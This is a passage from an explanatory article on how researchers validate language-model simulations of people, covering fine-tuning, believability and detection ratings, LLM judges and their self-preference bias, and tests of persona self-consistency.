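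Better models seem to improve estimates for whole populations. Open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters were worth 6 to 8 respondents on the older surveys, while the two strongest models were worth 21 and 23. It is less clear whether better models improve predictions about individuals. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation, 0.232, came from the older GPT-4.1 with randomness turned off. They have not tested the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

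Fine-tuning on human answers is probably the most direct way to calibrate a model, but its effects don't always carry over. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 data, but the fine-tuned version did not beat the ordinary one. Centaur, which other researchers had trained specifically to predict human behaviour, did worse than GPT, perhaps because its base model was weaker.

Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, tested whether fine-tuning on some people helps with others. They trained three small models on comments by 3,800 users in each of three languages and had them predict a comment by each of 650 different users, based on that user's earlier comments and a short biography. They compared the embedding of each predicted comment with that of the real one, so a smaller distance means a closer match in meaning. These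 are the results for Llama 3.1:

| Language | Distance before training | Distance after training | Length relative to real comments, before | Length relative to real comments, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.420 | 0.397 | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| German | 0.509 | 0.504 | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| Luxembourgish | 0.579 | 0.605 | 1.29 | 0.90 |

Training brought the English comments closer in meaning to the real ones, made almost no difference in German, and moved the Luxembourgish comments further away. Yet the Luxembourgish comments became more realistic in length, and their overlap in wording with the real ones rose slightly on one of the two measures. A researcher who checked only these surface features could have concluded that the training had worked.

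The improvement in English is also an average, so individual replies can still differ from what the real user wrote. When someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email, the real user replied that it was the story of their life, while the fine-tuned model told the person to be grateful for having a job.

Schwager and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may perform better in Luxembourgish. Their test holds out whole users, so it is good evidence about new people on the same platform. But because the training and test comments in each language come from the same collection, it doesn't show how the models would perform on another platform or after an event that changed what people were arguing about.

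## Ratings by lay people, experts and language models

Calibration needs human answers to a closely related question. Researchers who have none often ask a judge to look at the simulation's output instead. They might ask any of three things:

- **Believability** (or face validity): does this behaviour look plausible?
- **Detection:** did a person write this, or a machine?
- **Accuracy:** is this what such a person would do?

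Only the accuracy question directly addresses whether a simulation is right, and the judge may not know the answer. Suppose a hospital simulates how its nurses would react to a new shift system. A student in another country can say whether a simulated complaint sounds plausible and guess whether a machine wrote it, but has no idea whether the nurses would complain. Even the nurses may not know until they have worked the new shifts.

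Li and Tao point out that many different decision rules can produce equally plausible text. A simulated nurse who rejects the new shifts because of childcare is believable, and so is one who accepts them because of the extra pay. A judge's approval doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

Judges also usually see one answer at a time, so they can't tell whether a simulation produces each answer in the right proportion. Suppose 70% of the nurses would accept the new system and 30% would refuse. Judges rate acceptance 9 out of 10 for believability, but rate refusal 6 because it surprises them. A simulation that matches these proportions would then average 8.1, while a less accurate one in which every nurse accepts would average 9.

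### Believable villagers

The best-known believability study is *Generative Agents* (2023), by Park and colleagues, who later built the agents based on two-hour interviews. They filled a virtual village, Smallville, with 25 agents that plan their days, run into each other and talk. Each agent has a memory of its observations, its plans and its "reflections", more general conclusions that the language model draws from the observations.

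After two simulated days, the researchers interviewed the agents. They tested the agents' memory ("Who is running for mayor?") and asked about their plans, how they would react to a burning breakfast, and which new acquaintance they would like to spend time with. Each of 100 evaluators watched a replay of one agent's life and could read everything in its memory. They then ranked five answers to the same question from most to least believable.

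Four of the answers came from versions of the program with different amounts of memory. A crowdworker (someone paid to do small tasks online) wrote the fifth in the agent's voice after watching the same replay and reading the same memory.

| Who or what answered | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Full program | 29.89 |
| Program without reflections | 26.88 |
| Program without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
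| Human crowdworker | 22.95 |
| Program without any memory | 21.21 |

The scores use TrueSkill, a system for rating video game players by who beats whom. If the researchers used its standard settings, the scores imply that an evaluator would prefer the full program's answer to a crowdworker's about 88% of the time. The difference between the crowdworkers and the program without any memory was not statistically significant.

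The paper also describes the gap between the best and worst versions as eight standard deviations. The standard deviation here is the uncertainty of a TrueSkill score. Adding evaluators shrinks that uncertainty, so it would increase the figure even if nobody's opinion changed.

The ranking is good evidence that the memory system works, partly because an agent without memory can't answer questions such as who its neighbour is, and the evaluators could look up the right answers.

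The crowdworkers' low score is a problem for believability as a measure of how humanlike an answer is, because answers written by humans should score near the top of such a measure. Evaluators must have preferred something else, probably detail, fluency and correct use of the character's history.

The researchers say they included the crowdworkers to check for basic competence, not to show the best that humans could do. That is a fair defence of the experiment, since the workers were strangers playing a part for pay, but it doesn't justify reading the scores as a measure of realism. The villagers are fictional, so no real person's answers could have set the standard.

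*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) later found the opposite. Raters consistently preferred the human replies, and the quality of the models' replies fell as the dialogue went on. Whether human or model replies seem more believable may therefore depend on who writes the human replies and how long the conversation lasts.

The Smallville evaluators ranked interview answers, so the scores don't cover how the agents behaved in the village. Some agents walked into shops after closing time or into an occupied one-person bathroom. One wife greeted her husband formally and ended their chats with "It was good talking to you, as always." The researchers also tracked an invitation to a Valentine's Day party, which reached twelve agents, five of whom came. They checked that none of the agents had made up their knowledge of the party, but nobody can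 say how many of the twelve should have come.

### Telling human from machine

Detection tests are easier to score because the researchers know who wrote what. In *Social Simulacra* (2022), Park and colleagues used GPT-3 to fill planned online forums with conversations. Their program, SimReddit, takes a description of the forum, its rules and a few personas. They used it to recreate 50 real Reddit communities that opened after GPT-3's release, so the model could not have memorised their conversations.

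The researchers divided 200 participants into four groups. Each participant browsed the real communities and then saw 100 pairs of conversations, one real and one made up. A participant guessing at random would fail to pick the real conversation 50% of the time.

| Who or what made up the conversation | Error rate |
| --- | --- |
| SimReddit | 41% |
| SimReddit without personas | 34% |
| Human crowdworkers | 32% |
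| SimReddit without the description of the community | 21% |

Participants spotted the crowdworkers' conversations 68% of the time, even though people had written them. Participants were apparently looking for signs that the writer was an outsider rather than a machine. The bottom row fits this explanation, since GPT-3 often wrote something generic or off-topic when it had no description of the community. A simulated conversation could therefore pass if its subject and tone were right, even if real members would never take the positions in it.

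This was good enough for Park and colleagues' purpose. SimReddit is meant to show forum designers what could happen, not to predict what will, so a plausible simulated troll is useful even if no such troll ever appears on the real forum. Of 16 designers who tried it, 15 changed their plans after reading the simulated conversations, often by adding rules against behaviour they hadn't thought of.

Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *The Collective Turing Test*, using newer models and more careful controls. They paired real Reddit conversations with simulated ones of the same length and structure, and 203 people made 1,205 judgements about which was real. The readers correctly identified the real conversation 61% of the time. They were right more often when the simulation came from GPT-4o (66%) than when it came from Llama 3 70B (56%), whose style may be closer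 to casual forum posts.

A result of 61% shows only that one reader looking at one pair can't do much better, not that the conversations were nearly identical. If readers made their mistakes independently, a majority vote of 25 readers would be right about 87% of the time. In practice, some simulated conversations probably fool almost everyone, so voting would help less.

Bouleimen and colleagues also asked readers how they had recognised the machine-written text. They analysed the replies of the 58 people who got at least 80% of their choices right. These people mostly mentioned style, citing too little sarcasm and humour and too much formality and politeness. But each person judged only about six pairs. If all 203 readers had the same 61% chance of being right on each pair, about 50 of them would have reached 80% by luck. The 58 were probably not much better than everyone else, so their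 explanations may not deserve extra weight.

### Differences that readers miss

Readers can fail to tell two kinds of text apart for two reasons, which *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) calls a failure of encoding and a failure of readout. Encoding fails when the texts contain nothing that would reveal their source, and readout fails when the information is there but the reader doesn't use it. Passing such a test counts in a simulation's favour if the cause is a failure of encoding, but may only show that the readers were inattentive if the cause is a failure of readout.

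To separate the two, the researchers collected answers from people and GPT models to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. The experiments had 3,824 participants. The researchers also trained a simple statistical model to find the human answer in each pair from features such as length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition.

The statistical model was right 98.3% of the time for GPT-4's answers and 92.5% for GPT-5's. People found it much harder to recognise GPT-5. They were right roughly 55–60% of the time when asked to find the human answer and 65–70% when asked to find the machine's (converted from the study's sensitivity scores). The text almost always contained enough information to identify the source, so people's errors came mostly from failing to use it.

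*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to social media, where many simulations are set. Nine open models wrote replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish these replies from human ones.

With a persona in the prompt, which is the usual method, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model and platform. Examples of the user's own writing and relevant earlier posts made the replies harder to detect. Generating 20 replies and keeping the one that looked most human reduced the classifier's accuracy further, but only to 70–80%. Adding the persona description made almost no difference, and the largest model did no better than smaller ones.

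Pagan and colleagues conclude that human readers miss deeper differences, but they didn't test any readers themselves and rely on the Reddit experiment by Bouleimen and colleagues for evidence about them. The two studies used different models and texts. The classifier also had the advantage of learning from thousands of labelled examples, while the readers had no training. Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence, since people and the statistical model dealt with the same kind of answers.

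A detectable difference may also be irrelevant. A simulated voter who never makes typing errors could still vote exactly as the real one would. But on social media, toxicity and emotional tone were among the most reliable signs of a machine, even after the researchers improved the prompts. This matters a great deal for studies that measure toxicity, such as the one by Törnberg and colleagues.

Pagan and colleagues also had the replies that the real users had written, so they could compare detection with something closer to accuracy. They chose from the same 20 candidates in two ways and measured how similar in meaning the chosen reply was to the real one, on a scale where 1 means identical. These are the medians for Reddit:

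| How the researchers chose the reply | Similarity in meaning to the real reply |
| --- | --- |
| One reply from a persona prompt, no choice | 0.25 |
| The most human-looking of 20 | 0.19 |
| The closest in meaning of 20 | 0.36 |

Choosing the most human-looking reply gave a worse match to what the person had said. The two methods picked the same reply 5–10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The last row requires the real reply, so it can't be used in practice, but the table shows that a simulation can get better at passing for human while its replies move further from what the person said.

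### Experts as raters and as players

Asking someone who knows the subject is an obvious improvement on lay ratings. Hua and colleagues scored their First World War simulation against the historical record, and separately evaluated it with what they describe as an expert assessment. This assessment covered whether a country's actions fit its profile and were consistent from round to round.

The results are a narrative without scores, and some of the moves are awkward. In one run, Britain signs a non-intervention treaty with Austria-Hungary, then breaks it three rounds later and declares war. The explanation given is that Britain first wanted to stay neutral and later needed to help France. This is reasonable, but an assessor could have explained keeping the treaty equally well after seeing it, so neither decision could have counted against the simulation.

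The hindsight in the profiles is also a problem. A French agent that attacks Germany fits its vengeful profile, which shows that the model follows instructions but not that the instructions describe France correctly. More knowledgeable judges may not solve this. Underwood and colleagues found that their experts on historical prose agreed only moderately.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 experts with backgrounds in national security, the military, intelligence or academia play a wargame in 48 teams. Language models then played the same game.

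The game is about a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan in 2026. Players advise the American president. In the first move, they recommend when the navy may open fire and how it should use a new AI-enabled weapon. Whatever they recommend, the weapon then misfires and kills members of a Chinese maritime militia, and the players have to choose a response. There are 21 possible actions over the two moves, and no best answer.

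In each simulated game, one language model received the same briefing and the backgrounds of six players, and was told to write the players' discussion before choosing actions. The researchers ran 80 games for each version of the set-up and compared how often humans and models chose each action. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 of the 21 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

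With 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, the comparison can miss large differences, so GPT-3.5's 76% match rate does not mean it was right about 76% of the time. If half of the human teams chose an action, a model could choose it up to about 18 percentage points more or less often without the difference being significant. The match rate also gives every action equal weight, although some matter more than others. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was more likely than the newer models to fire at Chinese vessels.

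Other results are easier to interpret. A more hostile China changed the responses of humans and of all three models, while the weapon's accuracy had no significant effect on any of them. Better training for the weapon's crew changed the responses of GPT-3.5 but not those of the humans. The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate. Describing a whole team as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change its behaviour. A rater who read one transcript could hardly have noticed this last failure, because detecting it requires comparing many runs.

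The experts who played made their choices without seeing the model's, so those choices count as data. The researchers could count how many teams fired on a ship without anyone having to judge whether doing so was plausible. They could also measure how much experts differ among themselves and find out whether a model was too aggressive or too cautious. Other researchers can analyse the same choices differently. Raters, by contrast, judge a decision after seeing it, and their approval reflects the quality of the writing as well as the quality of the decision.

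The experts were playing a wargame, where nobody dies if they make a mistake, so this comparison doesn't show whether they would act the same way in a real crisis. Most players also had an American perspective. The models are now old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected newer ones to hold better discussions. The human data is still useful because anyone can run a current model through the same game and compare it with the same 48 teams.

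### Language models as judges

Recruiting 214 experts is slow and expensive, and even lay raters are too costly for a simulation that produces thousands of conversations. Many researchers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that rates the output in place of a person. How well this works depends heavily on what they ask it to rate.

*SOTOPIA* (2023), an early example, is an environment in which two characters with private goals act out a scene, such as haggling over a price, in up to 20 turns. Crowdworkers and GPT-4 rated 200 scenes on seven dimensions without knowing whether a person or a model played each character. The table gives the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the average human rating.

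| Dimension | When a model played the character | When a person played the character |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching the goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefit | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Effect on the relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Following social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Gaining knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Keeping secrets | 0.22 | – |

GPT-4 agreed best with people on whether a character had reached its goal, which a reader can usually check in the transcript. On believability, its ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with the human ratings, so they account for about 20% of the variation in them. When people played the characters, the figure was only 7%. Some of the disagreement comes from the human raters, who agreed only moderately with each other.

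The believability ratings may also have been too high to be useful. On the 20 hardest tasks, GPT-4 gave its own performances 9.25 out of 10 and human performances 9.10 to 9.15, although the two were easy to tell apart. GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people, and kept repeating the other character's statement before answering it. People were also better at reaching their goals. The ratings barely differed despite these differences in behaviour, so they were not a sensitive test of human likeness.

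A judge also has to understand who is speaking. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify the speaker of a line of dialogue from a novel, screenplay or educational video, given a short list of candidates with similar profiles. The best model was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. The test excluded dialogues that were easy for another model, Qwen-max, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary text. Models that reason before answering did better than others, and today's models may have narrowed the gap.

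More specific instructions can make language-model judges more accurate. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) compared judges that gave an overall impression of how well a reply fitted a persona with judges that assessed one aspect at a time, such as style or stance. On the hardest set of replies, one Qwen judge's accuracy on a strict measure rose from 36% with overall impressions to about 62% when it assessed aspects separately.

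A model acting as a judge can also favour its own answers. This is hard to measure because the model may prefer its own answer for being better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares how the model and outside judges rank the same answer. If a model ranks its own answer first and outside judges rank it third on average, the two-place difference is bias. In this study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did.

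Hiding the models' names did little to prevent the bias. When the researchers told the judges which model had written each answer, the bias fell by about 8%, although one would expect it to rise. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found almost the opposite. Their ten models judged sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. The judges did not favour their own selections when these were unlabelled, but they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, even when the label was false.

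The two results are compatible if models respond to a familiar style as well as to labels. Simulated conversations carry the style of the model that wrote them, so removing the names is unlikely to prevent bias, and a model from a different company is a safer judge than the one that ran the simulation. It is also better to avoid closely related models, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family.

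### Whether a model can check another model

One objection to using a language model as a judge, even an impartial one, is that the validation is circular. If the model simulating Republican voters produces stereotyped answers, a judge trained on similar text will probably rate them as realistic. The agreement between the two models then looks like confirmation, even though it results from a shared bias.

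Researchers can test a judge like any other instrument. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) gave GPT-5 Mini 998 real messages from chatbot users, along with an LLM's imitation of each, and asked it to rate how much each message resembled a real user's. The real messages averaged 4.07 and the imitations 2.94. The judge could therefore recognise the difference it was supposed to measure, at least for brevity, informality and the gradual release of information.

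Another test is whether a judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. Researchers often report this as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share expected if they chose independently. In *TwinVoice* (2025), a test for digital twins, kappa was 0.646 between the judge and human experts, and 0.673 between the experts. The task had four options, so if raters used them equally often, these values correspond to agreement on about 73% and 75% of items. With only 50 items, the true gap could easily be ten percentage points or more.

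A third method gives the judge a real reply for comparison. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), the judge saw a person's earlier behaviour, the person's real reply and a simulated one, and had to say which reply was real. The researchers trained their simulator with one company's model as the judge and evaluated it with another's, which makes it less likely that the simulator had only learned to write replies that one particular model picks as real.

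These tests only partly answer the objection. A judge that agrees with people will also share their mistakes, so if lay people find a stereotyped Republican believable, a judge validated against their ratings will too. And a judge that can recognise real replies in familiar conversations may not recognise them in the new situation that made the simulation necessary. An LLM judge can make a good rating study much cheaper, but it can't add knowledge about the simulated people that the models and human raters both lack.

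### Designing a better rating study

*Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 122 papers on role-playing agents and describes their choice of measures as inconsistent and often arbitrary. It recommends measures that suit the agents and the task, and gives the Smallville study as a good example. That study's measures do fit its aims, but whether ratings are related to real behaviour depends more on what the raters see and know than on which topics are measured.

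The hospital could test its raters with moderate effort. It has probably changed its shifts before and may have kept the nurses' written reactions. Researchers could simulate reactions to that earlier change as well as the new one, then mix the real and simulated reactions to the earlier change and ask raters to pick out the real ones. If the raters can't, their approval of the simulated reactions to the new change is weak evidence that those reactions are realistic.

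Researchers should show raters some of the real reactions under the wrong description, such as a night nurse's reaction under a day nurse's profile. Raters who don't notice the swap are judging whether the text sounds like a nurse in general. Researchers should also report how often raters reject real reactions, because readers need that figure to judge whether a 30% rejection rate for simulated reactions is bad.

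Blinding requires more than removing names, because typing errors, length and politeness can also reveal which reactions the machine wrote. These features may have nothing to do with the hospital's question. Someone outside the study could reduce each reaction to the decision and the reason for it, for example "accepts, but wants a three-month trial", so that raters judge only the substance. This would remove information about tone, so it would be the wrong approach if the researchers wanted to know how angry the nurses would be.

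The raters should be nurses at the hospital or people who manage them. Before they see any output, they should write down what they would do, or how many of their colleagues they expect to refuse. This takes a few minutes and has some of the advantages of the wargame, because a persuasive transcript can't influence the raters' answers.

Researchers need about 200 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of distinguishing raters who are right 60% of the time from raters who are guessing between two options. If twenty raters all judge the same ten pairs, their 200 judgements are not independent, because a single unusual pair affects all twenty raters.

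The researchers should report how well the raters agreed, separately for real and simulated reactions. Low agreement suggests that the question was unclear or that the raters didn't know the answer, and averaging their scores would hide this. Raters may also agree because they share a wrong idea of how nurses behave. For the real reactions, at least, the researchers can check whether the raters who agreed were right.

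## Whether simulated people are consistent with themselves

A researcher who can't find suitable raters can still question the simulated people more than once. If a simulated nurse refuses the new shifts in one run and accepts them in the next, although nothing has changed, neither answer is worth much. Self-consistency means agreement among a simulated person's own answers and actions, and checking it requires no human data. There are six common tests:

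| Test | Example for a simulated nurse | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same question again | "Would you accept the new shifts?" in two separate conversations | Yes, then no |
| Reworded question | "Would you be willing to work the new rota?" | A different answer from before |
| Reversed scale | "The new shifts would make my family life easier" and "The new shifts would make my family life harder" | Agreeing with both |
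| Answers that exclude each other | "Have you ever worked nights?" and "How did you sleep after your last night shift?" | "Never", then a description of bad sleep |
| Stated attitude against later action | A survey about the shifts, then a simulated staff meeting | Opposing the shifts in the survey, then voting for them without hearing a new argument |
| Long conversation | "How many children do you have?" at the start and after 50 messages | Two, then none |

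The results of consistency tests depend on how researchers run them. If they repeat a question within one conversation, the model can copy its earlier answer, whereas in a separate conversation it has only the persona to guide it. Researchers also need to report the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Near zero, a model gives almost the same answer to the same prompt every time, so it passes a repeated-question test whether or not the persona influenced the answer.

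The reversed scale reveals a general tendency to agree. Suppose the nurse gives 4 out of 5 to both statements about family life. Researchers reverse the second answer by subtracting it from 6, which gives 2, so the average is 3. Anyone who saw only the average would think the nurse was neutral about the shifts.

### Keeping to the persona

The simplest kind of consistency is between an agent's answers and its own description. To test this, Xiao, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Are LLMs from Believable AI?*, built SimulateBench, which has 65 characters from television series such as *The Simpsons* and *Breaking Bad*. The character profiles average about 3,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Ten models played characters and answered multiple-choice questions about their age, roles and relationships. Every question let the model answer that there was not enough information,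 which was correct when the profile didn't cover the subject.

GPT-4 did best, with 77% correct, and the weakest model got 46%. These main results are for one character. The published percentages are consistent with 90 questions that the character's profile answers and 52 that it doesn't. On those counts, GPT-4 would have got 89 of the 90 right but only 20 of the 52. Almost all of its errors were answers it invented when the profile gave none.

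Whether that is a fault depends on the simulation. In one example, GPT-3.5 played Homer Simpson and gave his religion as Christian, although the profile doesn't mention religion. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model inferred this from his ethnicity. But Homer goes to church in the series, so the answer may have come from training data about the series instead. A real survey respondent who is asked about religion doesn't reply that there is not enough information, so an agent in a simulated survey has to fill such gaps. To be self-consistent, it must fill them the same way each time, which SimulateBench does not test.

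Xiao and colleagues also changed one detail of a profile at a time, such as the character's age or surname, adjusted the affected questions, and measured how much the share of correct answers varied. They conclude that the models lack robustness. For GPT-4, however, the standard deviation across ages was only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for LongChat-7B, the least stable model. This measure can also miss inconsistencies, since two versions of a character may get the same number of questions wrong but miss different ones.

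*Social Science Meets LLMs* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrustSim, a set of 740 test cases from ten subjects, including economics, law and education. It tests the same trait in two formats. In one case, the model plays a pupil with limited English who is afraid to ask questions in class. A closed question asks whether the pupil would seek help and join study groups or cope alone. An open question then asks what the pupil would do about academic difficulties. GPT-4o judges each answer against a note on how such a character should respond.

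The inconsistency rate is the share of cases in which only one of the two answers fits the note. It was around 30% or higher for GPT-3.5 and the Mistral models, while Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B were much more consistent.

This inconsistency rate reflects both whether a model's answers agree with each other and how well they fit the persona. If the shy pupil says yes to study groups and then describes organising one, TrustSim counts the two answers as consistent because both contradict the persona. A model whose answers nearly always fit the persona also can't have a high inconsistency rate. Llama 3.1 70B's answers fitted about 94% of the time in each format, so its rate could be at most about 12%.

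Experts wrote the notes with language models, without observing anyone. One example from Huang and colleagues is that a rich man would never pocket $100 he found on the ground. A model scores well by agreeing with such assumptions, but some real rich men would keep the money and so fail the test. Huang and colleagues also trained seven models to imitate answers that the judge had approved. This raised GLM-4's score on the closed questions from 74% to 81%, without any data from the kinds of people being simulated.

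### Group averages that no population could produce

Contradictions can also appear between groups when no single agent contradicts itself. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, designed a quality check for researchers who have not yet paid for a human survey. They asked models to rate how harmful various claims were to specific groups, on a scale from 1 to 6, as a man, as a woman and as an average person. For each claim, some share of men q between 0 and 1 should satisfy

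average = q × men + (1 − q) × women

If men rate a claim 2 on average and women rate it 4, the average for the whole population must lie between 2 and 4. An average of 5 would require the share of men, q, to be −0.5. The weak test checks whether the overall average lies between the two groups' averages on a large enough share of the claims.

The strong test requires q, the share of men, to be the same for every claim on a topic. Suppose the ratings for one claim are 2 for men, 4 for women and 3 for the average person, so q is 50%. For a second claim they are 1, 5 and 4.6, so q is 10%. Each set of ratings is possible on its own, but together they fail the test because they imply different shares of men in the same population.

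Neumann and colleagues ran both tests on 96 combinations of model, divisive topic and prompt wording. In 12 combinations, the results were compatible with the average falling between the groups on at least 80% of claims, and in two they were compatible with it doing so on at least 90%. In 19 combinations, a single population could explain the ratings.

A model that shows no difference between men and women will usually fail the weak test, even though its error is missing a difference between the groups and its opinions are logically coherent. If all three personas have the same underlying opinion, random variation decides which of their averages falls in the middle, and the "average person" will be there only about a third of the time, ignoring ties.

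The second half of the check looks for that problem by comparing the models with what researchers expect. Men and women should agree about obviously true or false harmless claims, such as that a circle is round, and disagree about claims on abortion. Neumann and colleagues also collected about 1,600 human ratings. Their published figures imply the human gaps in the last row here:

| Women's average rating minus men's | Abortion claims | Harmless claims |
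| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | 3.42 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.10 | 0.11 |
| Human raters | about 1.8 | about 0 |

None of the nine models met both expectations. The verdict is a little strict, because GPT-4.1 failed on the harmless claims over a gap of 0.12 on a six-point scale, which is statistically significant but hardly matters. The errors on abortion are more serious. The oldest model nearly doubled the human gap between men and women, and the newer ones mostly erased it. Someone who knew only that men and women differ on abortion could have noticed without a survey that the gap was mostly missing, but would probably have accepted the exaggerated one.

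Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims made it meet the expectations on every topic tested, but its score on the weak test of logic fell from 44% to 19%. A model can therefore move closer to people on group differences while becoming less coherent, so a researcher who needs both properties has to test for each separately.

### Saying one thing and doing another

Many simulations survey their agents and then let them interact, so the survey should predict at least some of what follows. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* They first asked each agent for its opinion on a topic, such as taxes or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, on a scale from 1 to 5. Nine yes-or-no questions then measured its openness to other people's arguments. The agents discussed the topic in pairs, and an LLM judge rated their final agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers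 tested nine open models against six expectations from social psychology:

| Expectation | Models that met it |
| --- | --- |
| Pairs with similar opinions agree more | 5 of 9 |
| Telling both agents to take a firm stance makes allies agree more and opponents agree less | 1 of 9 |
| Two agents who share a dislike agree as much as two who share a liking | 0 of 9 |
| With identical opinions, agreement doesn't depend on how controversial the topic is | 0 of 9 |
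| Pairs that are more open agree more | 7 of 9 |
| Among opposed pairs, the least open agree least | 1 of 9 |

With Gemma 3 12B, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with the same opinion to 1.90 for pairs at opposite ends of the scale, which looks reasonable. But telling opponents to hold firm raised their agreement by 0.20, and the least open opponents agreed the most. Pairs that shared a strong dislike scored only 2.6, compared with 4.8 for those that shared a strong liking.

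Some of these failures may come from the test rather than the agents. Two agents who both dislike Pepsi say a lot of negative things about it, and the judge might mistake that criticism for disagreement with each other. The fourth expectation is very demanding, because two people who both score 5 on taxes can still disagree about which taxes, while there is less to disagree about with soft drinks. Mooney and colleagues didn't run the procedure on humans, so nobody knows how many of the six tests real pairs would pass. All nine models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters.

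The evidence for the drift towards agreement is more convincing, because the drift also appeared in the wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, where players simulated by three OpenAI models rarely disagreed even when told to debate. This could seriously mislead the hospital. A simulated survey might correctly show that 30% of nurses oppose the new shifts, but a simulated staff meeting might still end in near-unanimous support because the model tends to make conversations end well. Checking the survey against human data would not reveal this error.

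Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, used the Trust Game, which has no conversation to judge. The first player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. That amount is tripled, and the second player decides how much to return. The researchers asked three models how traits such as age or openness would affect the amount sent, then had the same models play the first player as 50 personas. They used a rank correlation to compare the predicted order of the persona groups, by amount sent, with their order in the game.

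When the models had to predict dollar amounts, the median correlation was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and zero for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are coarse because citizenship has only two values, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1, and a coin toss would give a perfect score half the time. The errors in effect size were clearer. Each model's predictions implied that openness would explain over 50 percentage points more of the differences between players than it did.

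Mannekote and colleagues then put beliefs about the traits into the prompt to see whether the agents would act on them. The table shows the median correlation between those beliefs and the amounts sent. For comparison, the first row uses the models' own beliefs, which were not put in the prompt.

| Beliefs in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
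| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| The model's own, slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| The model's own, strongly altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Both Llama models acted more consistently when reminded of their predictions, but none of the models reliably followed altered beliefs. A researcher can write a prompt describing a counterfactual society, such as one in which old people are more trusting than young people, but these results give little reason to expect the agents to behave accordingly.

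In a further experiment, the models predicted their own moves over six rounds against a second player who always returned a fixed amount. Most predictions got worse as the models predicted further ahead. People also mispredict their own behaviour, so some error is realistic, but it is hard to say how much without having human players make the same predictions.

Six rounds is short compared with a simulation that runs for weeks, and TrustSim uses single exchanges. Mooney and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models lost track of a persona's identity and preferences as a conversation went on. A researcher can check for this by copying the conversation at several points and asking each copy a few questions about the persona. The questions then stay out of the original conversation, where they could remind the agent who it is supposed to be. They should cover facts, such as how many children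 a nurse has, as well as opinions, because a good argument may change her opinion of the shifts.

### How far consistency limits accuracy

Classical test theory, a standard statistical account of measurement error, shows how consistency and accuracy are related. It treats a score X as a stable part T plus random error E. The reliability of the score is the share of its variance that comes from the stable part:

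r_XX = Var(T) / Var(X)

Test–retest reliability estimates this by correlating the answers from two occasions. If the errors are random, the correlation between two measures X and Y is

r_XY = r_T × √(r_XX × r_YY)

where r_T is the correlation between their stable parts. Since no correlation can be greater than 1,

|r_XY| ≤ √(r_XX × r_YY)

Suppose a hospital asks its nurses how satisfied they are with their shifts, and the reliability of their answers is 0.64. The nurses' digital twins answer the same question with a reliability of 0.81. The correlation between nurses and twins then can't exceed √(0.64 × 0.81), or 0.72. If the twins' reliability were only 0.04, the limit would be 0.16, and the hospital could reject the twins based on the consistency test alone, without collecting more human data.

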